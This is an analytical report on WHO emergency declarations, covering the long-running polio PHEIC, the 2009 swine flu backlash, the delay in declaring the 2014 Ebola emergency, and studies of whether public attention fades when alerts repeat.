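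The committee first discussed the length of the emergency in detail in August 2018, after more than four years. Infection Control Today's *IHR Emergency Committee Issues Statement on the International Spread of Poliovirus* (2018) reproduces the committee's statement. The committee called the long extension "an exceptional use of the IHR" and acknowledged that nobody had expected a PHEIC to last so long. It reported that some stakeholders questioned whether the continued declaration might weaken the PHEIC as a tool, and whether it was still useful. But the committee feared that ending the emergency abruptly would send the wrong message and reverse progress. It asked WHO staff to look for other ways to achieve the same results and report back in three months.

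In November the committee returned to the subject and called this "a legitimate debate", according to WHO's *Statement of the Nineteenth IHR Emergency Committee Regarding the International Spread* (2018). It no longer asked for alternatives to be found, and the statement described none. The committee also added a more ambitious defence, arguing that in an eradication programme the mere existence of the virus in a country calls for emergency measures. Taken literally, this would justify an emergency until the virus had disappeared everywhere, however small the risk to other countries had become.

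By December 2019 the debate had shrunk to a stock phrase. The statement of the 23rd meeting, republished by ReliefWeb, recognises concerns about the "lengthy duration" of the emergency. The same acknowledgement appeared repeatedly over the next three years, with changes in what followed it:

| Meeting | What the committee set against the concerns |
| --- | --- |
| June 2020, October 2020 and February 2021 | The situation "is extraordinary" |
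| 29th meeting, 2021 | The situation "remains risky" |
| November 2021 | There are "still significant risks" |
| October 2022 | There are "still significant risks", but exploring alternative IHR measures in the future is important |

The change from "extraordinary" to "risky" may matter because only "extraordinary" is among the three legal conditions for a PHEIC. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Ninth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* is the earliest of these statements to use the weaker term. The committee may only have been varying its language, and it still found unanimously that polio was a PHEIC. But by 2021 it was defending the length of the emergency by pointing to continuing risk, a standard almost any infectious disease could meet.

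WHO's *Statement of the thirty-third Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022) referred to alternatives four years after the committee had first asked for them. The conclusions of the next two statements, *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) and *Statement of the thirty-fifth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023), omitted the usual concern about duration. The concern returned in August 2023, when, according to CGTN (2023), the committee recognised the importance of exploring other measures, such as a review committee to advise on standing recommendations. Precision Vaccinations' *WHO Extends Polio Emergency Three Months* (2023) reported that the committee also felt it was too early to end the PHEIC.

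The conclusion of the January 2026 statement opens with the extension of the emergency and a finding that polio is not a "pandemic emergency". The acknowledgement of the emergency's duration that used to appear at this point is missing. This is only weak evidence that the committee has dropped the subject, because the acknowledgement also disappeared for two meetings in 2023 and then came back.

### Slower publication

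WHO now takes much longer to publish the committee's findings than it used to. The table gives the delay for 18 of the 46 meetings.

| Meeting | Date of meeting | Date of statement | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 28–29 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | 6 |
| 8th | 12 February 2016 | 1 March 2016 | 18 |
| 17th | 30 April 2018 | 10 May 2018 | 10 |
| 20th | 19 February 2019 | 1 March 2019 | 10 |
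| 21st | 14 May 2019 | 29 May 2019 | 15 |
| 23rd | 11 December 2019 | 7 January 2020 | 27 |
| 26th | 14 October 2020 | 22 October 2020 | 8 |
| 30th | 3 November 2021 | 23 November 2021 | 20 |
| 33rd | 12 October 2022 | 1 November 2022 | 20 |
| 34th | 25 January 2023 | 2 February 2023 | 8 |
| 35th | 3 May 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 9 |
| 39th | 8 July 2024 | About 13 August 2024 | 36 |
| 40th | 6 November 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 27 |
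| 42nd | 18 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 40 |
| 43rd | 1 October 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 41 |
| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 49 |
| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 103 |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 44 |

The median delay was 10 days for the 11 meetings up to May 2023 and 41 days for the seven since July 2024. The dates of the last two statements come from *Polio* (2026) by TravelHealthPro, a British travel health service, and the date of the 45th meeting comes from WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

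The delay after the 45th meeting was longer than the three months for which the Director-General can extend the recommendations. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative says the extension took effect in May 2026, which would mean it ended in August, around the time WHO published the statement. The committee did not meet again until 30 September, so either the recommendations lapsed for several weeks or WHO was counting from a later date. Any lapse probably had little practical effect, since nobody seems to have treated the emergency as over.

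The delays do not prove that WHO itself has come to treat the polio emergency as routine, but it did move faster for a newer one. It issued recommendations on Ebola three days after the Ebola committee's first meeting on 19 May 2026, while the polio findings from five days earlier stayed unpublished until late August.

There are other explanations, however. The staff who would have prepared the polio statement may have been busy with Ebola, which would suggest competition between emergencies rather than indifference to polio. The polio statements have also become harder to write. The committee assessed ten infected countries in 2014, but after the 46th meeting it changed the status of 21 countries and territories, and each change may need checking with the government concerned. WHO has also had to cut staff since the United States, its largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would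 leave. Since September 2025, the committee has also had to consider whether polio is a pandemic emergency.

Neither the American withdrawal nor the amended rules can explain the start of the slowdown, because WHO was already taking about five weeks in the summer of 2024. Ebola plausibly explains the exceptional 103-day delay, but the delay was 49 days before that outbreak and fell to 44 while it was still going on. An increase in routine work seems at least as likely a cause as a loss of interest, though the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

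### Should WHO end the emergency?

One argument for ending the polio emergency is that a PHEIC is the wrong instrument for it. In *Worldwide poliomyelitis outbreaks*, a *Journal of Travel Medicine* article about the risk of polio at mass gatherings, Al-Tawfiq, Kattan and colleagues (2023) argue that diseases like polio need tiered or graded strategies. A PHEIC is either on or off, so in their view it does not suit a continuing problem like polio. Yet they also warn that vaccine-derived outbreaks create further risks worldwide.

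If people learn from polio that a PHEIC can last indefinitely and require nothing new of them, they may also respond less to PHEICs for other diseases. Stakeholders had raised this worry with the committee by 2018. It is plausible, but it depends on people connecting the two emergencies, and a health minister who barely knows that polio is a PHEIC will not draw any conclusion from it about Ebola.

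The case for keeping polio's emergency status depends on what would be lost without it. Supporters can point to traveller vaccination and political leverage, and to the message that ending the emergency would send.

There is a clear reason to vaccinate travellers: those who carry the virus usually do not know it. In 2018 the committee wrote that there was "sound evidence" that the temporary recommendations had helped reduce international spread, and cited two studies. A 2015 study led by Annelies Wilder-Smith examines the potential for travellers to spread wild poliovirus, and a 2017 study by Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson models the costs and benefits of vaccinating travellers from exporting countries. By February 2016, almost two years after the measure began, the committee had asked more than once for this kind of analysis.

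Both are modelling studies, so their findings about the recommendations depend on assumptions about how far polio would have spread without the recommendations. *Poliovirus IHR Emergency Committee* lists Wilder-Smith as a member for the first 14 meetings, though she had left by the time the committee cited her work. Her membership doesn't make the research wrong, but it does make the committee's evidence less independent of the committee than the phrase "sound evidence" might suggest.

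The rule also had critics from the start. In *Polio Travel Restrictions*, published in a Pakistani medical journal, Jooma (2014) called vaccinating every air traveller from Pakistan unnecessarily punitive and probably ineffectual. He argued that the people who had carried the virus abroad had mainly travelled by land, and he suspected that WHO was responding to donors frustrated by missed eradication targets. His point about land routes was a good one. In early 2016, vaccination at the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan still covered only children under ten, and the committee itself noted that much of the spread occurred over land. By May 2019 the two countries were vaccinating people of all ages at key crossings.

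Vaccinating travellers may not require an emergency declaration, even if it works. When India was declared polio-free, shortly before the PHEIC, it required proof of vaccination from Pakistani travellers. The IHR also provide for standing recommendations, and for temporary ones after an emergency ends.

Political leverage would be harder to replace. WHO asks heads of state or government to declare polio a national public health emergency, and some countries have done so. When Papua New Guinea declared one over a vaccine-derived outbreak in 2018, the committee cited this as a sign that the recommendations were useful. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its vaccine-derived outbreak an emergency the same year and funded an operations centre and a national coordinator. WHO wanted actions like these, but both governments were facing new outbreaks of their own and might have acted anyway.

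The committee is right that ending the emergency abruptly could mislead people. After dozens of renewals, an ending would come as a surprise, and people might well take it to mean that polio was beaten. Waiting longer increases this risk, which in turn strengthens the argument against ending the emergency. WHO could reduce the risk by announcing well in advance what would end the emergency and which measures would stay in place.

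On balance, there are strong reasons to continue some international measures against polio, but much weaker reasons to think they need a PHEIC. The committee came close to this position when it called for alternatives in 2018, 2022 and 2023, and it has never shown that the alternatives would fail.

### Does the status still change behaviour?

The declaration soon affected travel. In July 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued interim guidance on polio vaccination for travel to and from countries affected by wild virus, warning travellers that they might need proof of vaccination to leave some of those countries. By early 2016, Afghanistan was applying the rules to travellers of all ages at Kabul airport.

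TravelHealthPro was still using the committee's country lists in November 2026. After the 46th meeting, it told British travellers and clinicians that changes in the status of those 21 countries and territories might alter the vaccination advice for people going there. So a committee decision can still affect whether someone gets a polio booster before a trip. However, the useful part of the decision is the list of countries, which WHO could publish without a PHEIC.

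A renewal alone seems to have had little effect on some expert readers. In March 2019, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, published a notice about the committee's 20th meeting. It stated in the headline that the committee's conclusions did not change the agency's risk assessment for Europe (ECDC, 2019). The agency had used the same wording after the 18th meeting (ECDC, 2018) and the 17th.

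ECDC explained in its *Statement of the Seventeenth IHR Emergency Committee Regarding the International Spread* (2018) that continuing transmission meant a continuing risk of imported polio. The agency already followed the disease closely, so its response suggests that the declaration no longer gave it new information, rather than that it had stopped believing the declarations or grown used to them.

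The bigger problem may be that less specialised audiences do not know about the emergency. The 2016 commentary in Gulf Times compared polio with Ebola in West Africa, whose emergency had begun later and already ended, and questioned whether world leaders were paying enough attention. By 2021, *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* described polio as still a PHEIC "unbeknown to many". Neither source includes a survey, so these are only the impressions of people who cared about the subject.

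WHO ended the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies in May 2023. On 21 May the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2023) published an article, evidently as a reminder, pointing out that polio was now the world's only PHEIC. The article said this status allowed a faster response, emergency funding and measures such as traveller vaccination. This was news because the other emergencies had ended, not because polio's own status had changed.

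Better evidence could come from records that WHO asked countries to provide. In 2016 WHO told exporting countries to report every month how many travellers they had vaccinated and how many residents they had stopped from travelling. By August 2018 it asked only for a "regular report" on implementation. Comparing those figures over time, and with the number of people leaving each country, would show whether compliance fell as the emergency grew older. The comparison should exclude mid-2020, when the committee warned that closed borders might prevent countries from enforcing the rules. A fall in compliance would still need explaining, because vaccine shortages or conflict could also cause one, but the figures would measure how people responded to the alert rather than how often WHO renewed it.

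## Why did the 2009 swine flu declaration cause a backlash, and did it delay later alarms?

The polio emergency has lasted more than twelve years without causing much public anger, but critics were calling the swine flu pandemic "fake" well before its 16-month emergency ended. They accused WHO of raising its highest alert over a mostly mild disease, and some believed it had done so to help companies sell vaccine.

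A backlash like this could weaken later alarms by making people believe WHO less, in the way Bayes' rule describes. It could also make WHO more cautious about raising the next alarm, so that it comes late. Some people have explained WHO's slowness over Ebola in 2014 this way. The swine flu backlash may have contributed to that delay, but there is better evidence for other causes.

### Two alarms for one virus

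In early 2009 Mexico had outbreaks of flu-like illness at a time of year when flu normally fades. In La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people, 444 had fallen ill by 6 April. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States found that patients in Mexico and two children in California had the same new H1N1 influenza virus. By the next day Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, including 59 deaths. These details come from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review of WHO's response by a committee of outside experts chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine.

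WHO's Emergency Committee met for the first time on 25 April and agreed that the outbreaks were a PHEIC. Chan declared one the same day.

Most critics were less interested in the PHEIC than in a separate alarm. WHO had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, and it raised the alert from phase 3 to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June. Chan ended both the PHEIC and phase 6 on 10 August 2010. Fineberg (2014), in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, sets out what each phase meant and what WHO expected affected countries to do:

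| Phase | Situation | Main action in affected countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No flu virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Make plans |
| 2 | A flu virus circulating in animals has infected people | Make plans |
| 3 | People have caught a new virus in scattered cases or small clusters | Make plans |
| 4 | The virus can sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain it quickly |
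| 5 | It has caused sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
| 6 | It has also done so in at least one country in another region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |

None of these definitions mentions how ill the virus makes people. A new flu virus that caused nothing worse than a cold would have reached phase 6 if it had spread widely enough.

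The table also shows why the review committee called the phases "needlessly complex". There were six phases but only three different responses for affected countries. The move from phase 5 to phase 6 was WHO's most alarming announcement of the year, but it did not change the main actions WHO asked governments to take, even in countries the virus had not yet reached.

### A mild disease at the top of the scale

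WHO did tell people that the disease was mostly mild. On 11 May 2009 it posted an assessment on its website that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people". Two days before the move to phase 6, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of the response, told reporters that the change would not mean people were getting sicker. When Chan announced phase 6, she said that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms.

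But people had good reason to expect something worse. Governments had spent years preparing for a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Someone who had read that page and then heard that the world had reached phase 6, the highest level, could easily have missed the word "moderate".

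WHO then explained itself to the public less often. It disbanded its enlarged communications team in mid-June, after six weeks, and stopped holding routine press conferences about the pandemic after declaring phase 6. WHO's review committee called the decision to communicate less "ill-advised", though Chan and her staff testified that WHO could not keep so many people on the work.

Fukuda later defended the decision to leave severity out of the phases. *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* (Mara, 2010) reports that he called severity hard to define and harder to measure quickly, since it could vary between countries and change during an outbreak. This is a good reason not to delay an alert until severity is known, but it doesn't explain why WHO had no clear measure of severity to publish alongside the phase. The review committee recommended that WHO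 develop one, using hospital admissions, deaths and the strain on health services, and state how uncertain each estimate was. The committee thought the definition of a pandemic should still depend only on spread.

### The accusations

Critics accused WHO of quietly changing the definition of a pandemic so that swine flu would qualify. On 4 May 2009, nine days after declaring the PHEIC, WHO had edited its website to remove a phrase about enormous numbers of deaths, without telling readers. WHO's review committee accepted WHO's explanation that the old wording described an H5N1 pandemic and that the official definition had always depended on spread alone. The committee also concluded that changing the page without notice had invited suspicion.

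The edit did not affect whether swine flu reached phase 6, because the criteria for the phases did not include severity. But WHO had given the public two contradictory descriptions of a pandemic, as its critics said. Fineberg himself wrote in 2014 that the role of severity in defining a pandemic "remains ambiguous".

Critics also complained that WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. Its chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie, told the review that this was partly to stop drug companies from approaching them. His was the only name known outside the committee, and he said no company had contacted him, as Mara reported. However, secrecy only protects experts from new approaches, and it prevents journalists from finding out about ties they already have.

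WHO published the committee members' names when the emergency ended. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO had not considered any of them serious enough to exclude anyone. WHO normally withheld experts' names only until a consultation was over, and most consultations lasted a day or two. This one lasted more than 15 months, and until it ended people could only guess who was advising Chan and who might be paying them.

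The most serious accusation was that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions. Some governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccine if WHO declared phase 6, so the declaration was worth a lot of money to manufacturers. In June 2010 an investigation by the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. The same month, Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, called for more transparency in a critical report for the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights and democracy.

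At a Council of Europe hearing in January, Fukuda had already denied improper influence, and Chan wrote to the *BMJ* denying any conflict of interest. The review committee interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives and read internal documents. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to.

The timing of phase 6 supports this finding. On 5 June the Emergency Committee decided it had too little information to advise moving up from phase 5. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 confirmed cases. If WHO had wanted to trigger the vaccine contracts, it could have made a reasonable case for declaring phase 6 before 11 June.

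That argument does not fully answer the *BMJ*, which was concerned with guidance that experts wrote years before the pandemic. If advisers with ties to industry had already encouraged governments to buy drugs and vaccines, nobody needed to rush the declaration of phase 6. WHO also set up the review itself, so a determined critic could question its independence. But the committee heard from its opponents, including Flynn and the *BMJ*'s editor, Fiona Godlee. It also published its main findings before its last meeting so that outsiders could comment, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011), a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

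WHO made these accusations harder to answer by responding slowly. Critics began making them in the media in July 2009, but WHO did not reply until 3 December, when it posted a note about conflicts of interest on its website. The review committee thought that WHO's refusal to admit real mistakes, such as the secrecy and the unexplained edit, had weakened its defence against the false charges.

### Was it a false alarm?

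Governments reported about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths to WHO, but this is a severe undercount because most people who died of the virus were never tested for it. Fineberg quotes two later modelling studies. One, led by Fatimah Dawood, estimated between 105,700 and 395,600 deaths in the first year, and the other, led by Lone Simonsen, estimated between 123,000 and 203,000. Dawood's range covers only respiratory deaths. With deaths from heart disease and strokes included, her team's central estimate was about 284,500, or 15 times the confirmed count.

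Fineberg points out that deaths on that scale were still similar to those in a relatively mild year of seasonal flu. But seasonal flu mainly kills old people, while 87% of the Americans who died in the pandemic were under 65. Compared with a typical flu season, the risk of death in the United States was about seven times as high for children and about twelve times as high for working-age adults. Measured by years of life lost, the pandemic was therefore worse than a normal season.

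The early evidence had pointed to something worse. In one study of 899 patients in hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill and about 24 of those (41%) died, nearly 3% of all the patients. This is weak evidence of the risk to an infected person, because people with mild illness do not go to hospital and nobody knew how many there were. As late as August, a panel of scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the actual death toll.

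Whether swine flu was a false alarm depends on what the alarm meant. Both alarms met their formal criteria, which did not require the disease to be severe. But many people thought phase 6 meant a catastrophe like the one they had been told to expect from bird flu, and none came. If they concluded that WHO exaggerates, that was not unreasonable, because WHO had helped create the expectation.

### What the unused vaccine shows

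Leftover vaccine became a symbol of the supposed overreaction. By April 2010 the United States had used less than half of the doses it had bought, according to a *Washington Post* report that Mara cites. France ordered 94 million doses, later cancelled 50 million, and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

These surpluses are poor evidence that people had stopped believing WHO. Governments ordered doses expecting each person to need two, but trials then showed that one was enough for most people. The French order would have covered about 47 million people at two doses each, roughly three-quarters of the population. With one dose per person, it would have been enough for everyone in the country, with about 30 million doses left over.

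France's low vaccination rate, less than a tenth of the population, is more informative, but it has several possible causes. Vaccine production was slow because the virus grew poorly in the chicken eggs used to make it. Flu activity in the United States peaked in October and November 2009, and by the time vaccine was plentiful, people in some countries had lost interest. Someone who declined vaccination in January 2010 may simply have noticed that the outbreak was fading.

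Others were afraid of the vaccine. Companies had developed it in a few months, and some people worried about this speed or about the adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response. People who refused the vaccine because it seemed dangerous may still have believed that the flu was dangerous, so we can't tell from the number of unused doses whether people feared the vaccine or dismissed the flu.

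Fears about vaccine safety probably had a larger effect on later attitudes. When Chan ended the emergency on 10 August 2010, she praised the vaccine's "excellent safety profile". Later that month, authorities in Sweden and Finland began investigating cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in young people who had received one brand, Pandemrix. Later research confirmed a raised risk. The cases came to light too late to explain why people refused vaccination in 2009, but they may have led some people to trust health authorities less afterwards, whatever they thought of the phase 6 declaration.

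Some poorer countries complained that they could not get enough vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly too late to do much good.

### New phases, but no emergency fund

WHO's review committee suggested replacing the six phases with a simpler set, perhaps just baseline, alert and pandemic. In 2013 WHO adopted four phases, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition (the return to normal). It also advised each country to base its response on its own risk assessment rather than on the global phase, so a mild pandemic no longer had to trigger plans made for a severe one. But in an April 2014 interview reported in CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, Fineberg said WHO had still not completely spelled out how to measure severity or what part it should play in the definition of a pandemic.

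Other reforms did not happen. The swine flu review committee had asked governments to create a US$100 million emergency fund and a larger reserve of experts whom WHO could send to outbreaks. Neither existed by 2014, so WHO entered the Ebola outbreak without them. Governments may have felt less urgency after a mild pandemic, though they were also cutting budgets after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Did the criticism make WHO slow on Ebola?

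WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Chan did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, 138 days later, when the virus had killed nearly 1,000 people. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails and memos showing that WHO staff had discussed a declaration two months before Chan made it. CBS News carried the story as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

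Staff had been worried since the spring. In mid-April an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office asked for half a dozen experienced responders in an email headed "WE NEED SUPPORT". A colleague called for a drastic change of course. That month, a WHO spokesman said publicly that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

On 4 June a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand opposed the idea, writing that she saw a declaration as a "last resort" because it would oblige WHO to issue recommendations that might hurt the affected country without helping to control the disease. On 10 June Briand, Fukuda and others warned Chan in a memo that declaring an emergency, or even calling a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

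The best evidence that swine flu contributed to the delay comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, independent experts whom Chan appointed in March 2015. The panel concluded that there were "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency, and it listed criticism of WHO for declaring a PHEIC over H1N1 among the causes. The panel had met senior WHO staff, so it may have heard this from people who took part in the decision. But it mentioned the criticism in only one clause of a long list, and did not say how much it mattered or where the claim came from.

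Chan had declared the 2009 emergency. Fukuda had defended WHO before the Council of Europe, and four years later he was one of the officials who sent Chan the memo about a "hostile act". At least one of them probably had the 2009 backlash in mind.

Yet the passages that journalists have quoted from the documents do not mention swine flu. The officials wrote about offending governments, damaging economies and what a declaration could achieve. The omission is only weak evidence against the theory, because people seldom admit in a work email that they are afraid of being criticised again.

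Polio is a bigger problem for the idea that the swine flu backlash delayed the Ebola declaration. Chan declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, a month before Briand called a declaration a last resort for Ebola. A general fear of crying wolf should have affected both decisions. Polio may have been a safer choice, because WHO had been fighting it for decades and was unlikely to be accused of inventing a threat. But if so, the fear was selective, and an explanation of why WHO held back would still have to include something about Ebola itself.

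The dates also limit how much of the delay the criticism could explain. The published documents show no sign of a formal proposal for a declaration during the first 73 days, from 23 March to 4 June. Officials knew of the proposal and resisted it during the remaining 65 days. Fear of criticism might have discouraged an earlier proposal, but there are more direct explanations for those early weeks.

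### Other explanations for the delay

One explanation is that experts did not think Ebola could cause an epidemic on this scale. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, writes that books and films in the 1990s made Ebola famous as a terrifying virus that might reach any city, but that by 2014 specialists saw it as a rare disease of remote African forests, which a small team could stop with basic hygiene and contact tracing. The roughly two dozen earlier outbreaks had killed only about 1,500 people. In Sierra Leone, WHO officials reassured a British doctor, Oliver Johnson, that Ebola had never caused a major urban outbreak.

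The figures seemed to confirm this view for a while. New cases fell in April, and by the end of May Liberia had gone more than seven weeks without one. International teams began to leave. In fact, many sick people were avoiding treatment centres because they distrusted the foreign staff, and Guinea's government was sharing figures only for confirmed cases. Armand Sprecher, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), noticed that the few patients still arriving were so ill that they died quickly, which does not happen at the end of an outbreak.

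Honigsbaum's account explains well why WHO did not declare an Ebola emergency in the spring and why it treated polio differently. Polio threatened an eradication campaign in which WHO had invested for decades, and WHO had no comparable programme at risk from Ebola. His account is less convincing for June and July, when WHO's own staff in Africa wanted a declaration and MSF was warning that the outbreak was out of control.

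Honigsbaum also describes a less obvious way in which swine flu may have delayed the Ebola declaration. After the controversy, WHO introduced a grading system for emergencies, partly to make its decisions more transparent. In March 2014 officials recommended grade 2 for Ebola, which signalled "moderate public health consequences", and WHO did not raise it to grade 3 until late July. The moderate grade may have made a PHEIC seem excessive. But the grades were separate from the IHR and did not prevent Chan from declaring an emergency. Honigsbaum also emphasizes the IHR rule that governments must always report wild polio but must assess Ebola before deciding whether to report it. That rule cannot explain much of the delay, because WHO had known about the outbreak since March.

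Diplomacy is the strongest explanation for the summer delay, because the officials gave it themselves at the time. They worried about angering the affected governments, harming their economies, and affecting the pilgrimage to Mecca that October. The panel similarly found that WHO's culture was not well suited to challenging its member states.

WHO denied this. In an AP report carried by CTV News, a spokeswoman said that political considerations "did not play a role" and that journalists had misread the documents. WHO argued that spread among Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone did not justify an emergency because people crossed the borders between them so freely. It was waiting to see whether other countries were at risk, which became clear in July when a sick passenger from Liberia landed in Nigeria.

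This defence is hard to accept, because the virus was already in three countries. The memo of 10 June had warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, so WHO knew of a wider risk well before the passenger reached Nigeria. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had activated its emergency centre for Ebola on 9 July.

The officials' concern for the affected economies had some basis. In 2009, several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, and some cancelled flights to Mexico, although WHO advised against restricting travel or trade. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel reported that after the Ebola declaration, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice. These restrictions hurt the affected economies and made it harder to get staff and supplies in. If officials had learned from 2009 that a declaration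 hurts the country that reports an outbreak, swine flu could have made them cautious even if they had no fear for WHO's reputation.

A lack of money and a heavy workload also mattered, but they probably affected WHO's response more than the declaration. Its outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013. At a meeting on 2 June 2014, a WHO scientist warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". CIDRAP notes that WHO was then dealing with polio, the respiratory disease MERS and several humanitarian crises. Overworked staff may miss signs of danger or take longer to act on them. But a declaration costs very little and may persuade donors to help, which gives an agency short of money a reason to make one.

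The likely effect of an earlier declaration is hard to judge. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO representative in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said it would have saved lives. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, argued that the actual declaration had mainly prompted countries to restrict travel rather than send help. The largest pledges, including up to 3,000 American troops, came in September, more than a month after the declaration. By then Americans with Ebola had arrived in the United States for treatment, which may have done as much as the declaration to get the attention of rich countries.

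The evidence suggests that experts underestimated Ebola in the spring and that WHO put diplomacy first in June and July. The criticism over swine flu may have made officials somewhat more hesitant, but the delay would make sense without it.

### Quick and slow declarations since 2014

After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, critics said WHO had been too slow. If WHO simply reacted to the latest criticism, it should have become quicker to declare emergencies, and at first it did. In February 2016 Chan declared one over a cluster of birth defects before scientists had established that the Zika virus was causing them. But when Ebola broke out in the eastern DRC in 2018, the Emergency Committee met three times without recommending a PHEIC. Tedros declared one after its fourth meeting, in July 2019, by which time more than 1,600 people had died. Neither the 2009 backlash nor the one after 2014 predicts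 both the quick declaration over Zika and the slow one over Ebola.

The declaration of May 2026 was much faster. ECDC's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reported 80 suspected deaths in the DRC at the time. When WHO knew of 79 deaths in Guinea on 24 March 2014, its officials recommended the internal grade for a moderate emergency.

Tedros could move quickly because he did not wait for the Emergency Committee. He acted under the second paragraph of Article 12 of the IHR. Under that paragraph, if the Director-General and the affected country agree that there is an emergency, the committee only advises on the temporary recommendations. Tedros consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and cited "the need for urgent action", according to WHO.

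The IHR contained the same procedure in 2014, so Chan did not have to wait under the rules. But the political situation was different then, because Guinea was playing down its outbreak and WHO had to send Briand there to ask for more openness. By 2026 everyone involved also knew what Ebola could do in West African cities. The quick declaration therefore shows that WHO's caution was not permanent, but not how much of the earlier caution came from swine flu.

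Declaring an emergency before consulting a committee also carries a risk, as 2009 showed. When critics attacked the swine flu decisions, Chan could at least say that a panel of experts had advised her, even if she would not name them. If the 2026 outbreak had faded within a week, Tedros would have had to defend a decision he had made before any committee considered it.

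## Do people pay less attention when alerts repeat or never end?

WHO's record shows how officials have used emergency declarations, but not whether the public responds less to later or longer ones. Researchers have studied that question using internet searches, surveys, casualty records and mobile phone location data, though mostly for alerts other than WHO's.

The studies cover alerts that repeat, such as WHO's successive Ebola emergency declarations, measures that last, such as COVID-19 restrictions, and warnings that prove false, as about three-quarters of American tornado warnings do. Most of the studies found that people's responses weakened in some way, but few could show why.

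### Repetition: searches about Ebola

*Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (Öztürk and Aylı, 2026) compared worldwide Google searches for "Ebola" during six outbreaks since 2014. Google gives each month a score relative to the busiest month in the period, which scores 100, and does not publish the number of searches. The table shows the three outbreaks that WHO declared emergencies.

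| Outbreak | Cases | Peak score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Africa, 2014–2016 | More than 28,600 | 100 | 7.8 |
| Eastern DRC, 2018–2020 | 3,481 | 5 | 1.0 |
| DRC and Uganda, 2026 | More than 3,300 by July | 6 | 3.3 |

Peak interest fell by 95% between the first two emergencies, but outbreak size could account for most of that drop, and fatigue may explain only the remainder. The West African epidemic was about eight times as large as the outbreak in the eastern DRC. If interest rose in proportion to cases, the DRC peak would have been about 12% of the West African one, compared with the actual 5%.

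Location could explain much of the rest, because no later outbreak came as close to Americans as Ebola did in 2014. Searches peaked two months after WHO's declaration, in October 2014, when Ebola was spreading to health workers in the United States. The searches in the study were mainly in English, so the peak partly reflects Americans worrying about catching the disease in their own country.

The later outbreaks show no clear downward trend. Two smaller ones, in Uganda in 2022 and the Kasaï region of the DRC in 2025, scored 1 or less. The 2026 outbreak scored slightly higher than the one in 2018–2020, although it was the third Ebola emergency and the ninth PHEIC overall. If each new declaration made the public pay less attention, the 2026 outbreak should have scored lower. Its peak may have risen since the data were collected in July, because the outbreak has grown so much.

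The difference in average scores is less meaningful because the 2018–2020 average includes many quiet months, while the 2026 average covers only the start of the outbreak. The paper gives the lengths of these periods as 23 weeks and three weeks, but the units are probably months, since the data are monthly and the earlier outbreak lasted almost two years.

Öztürk and Aylı caution that the decline does not prove fatigue. They write that it is equally consistent with less news coverage, more remote outbreaks, better outbreak control and competition from other events such as COVID-19. They did not measure news coverage, and they lacked usable data on French-language searches, although French is the DRC's official language. Search data also do not measure action, since a donor or a health ministry can respond to an outbreak without looking up "Ebola" on Google.

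### Duration: attention to COVID-19

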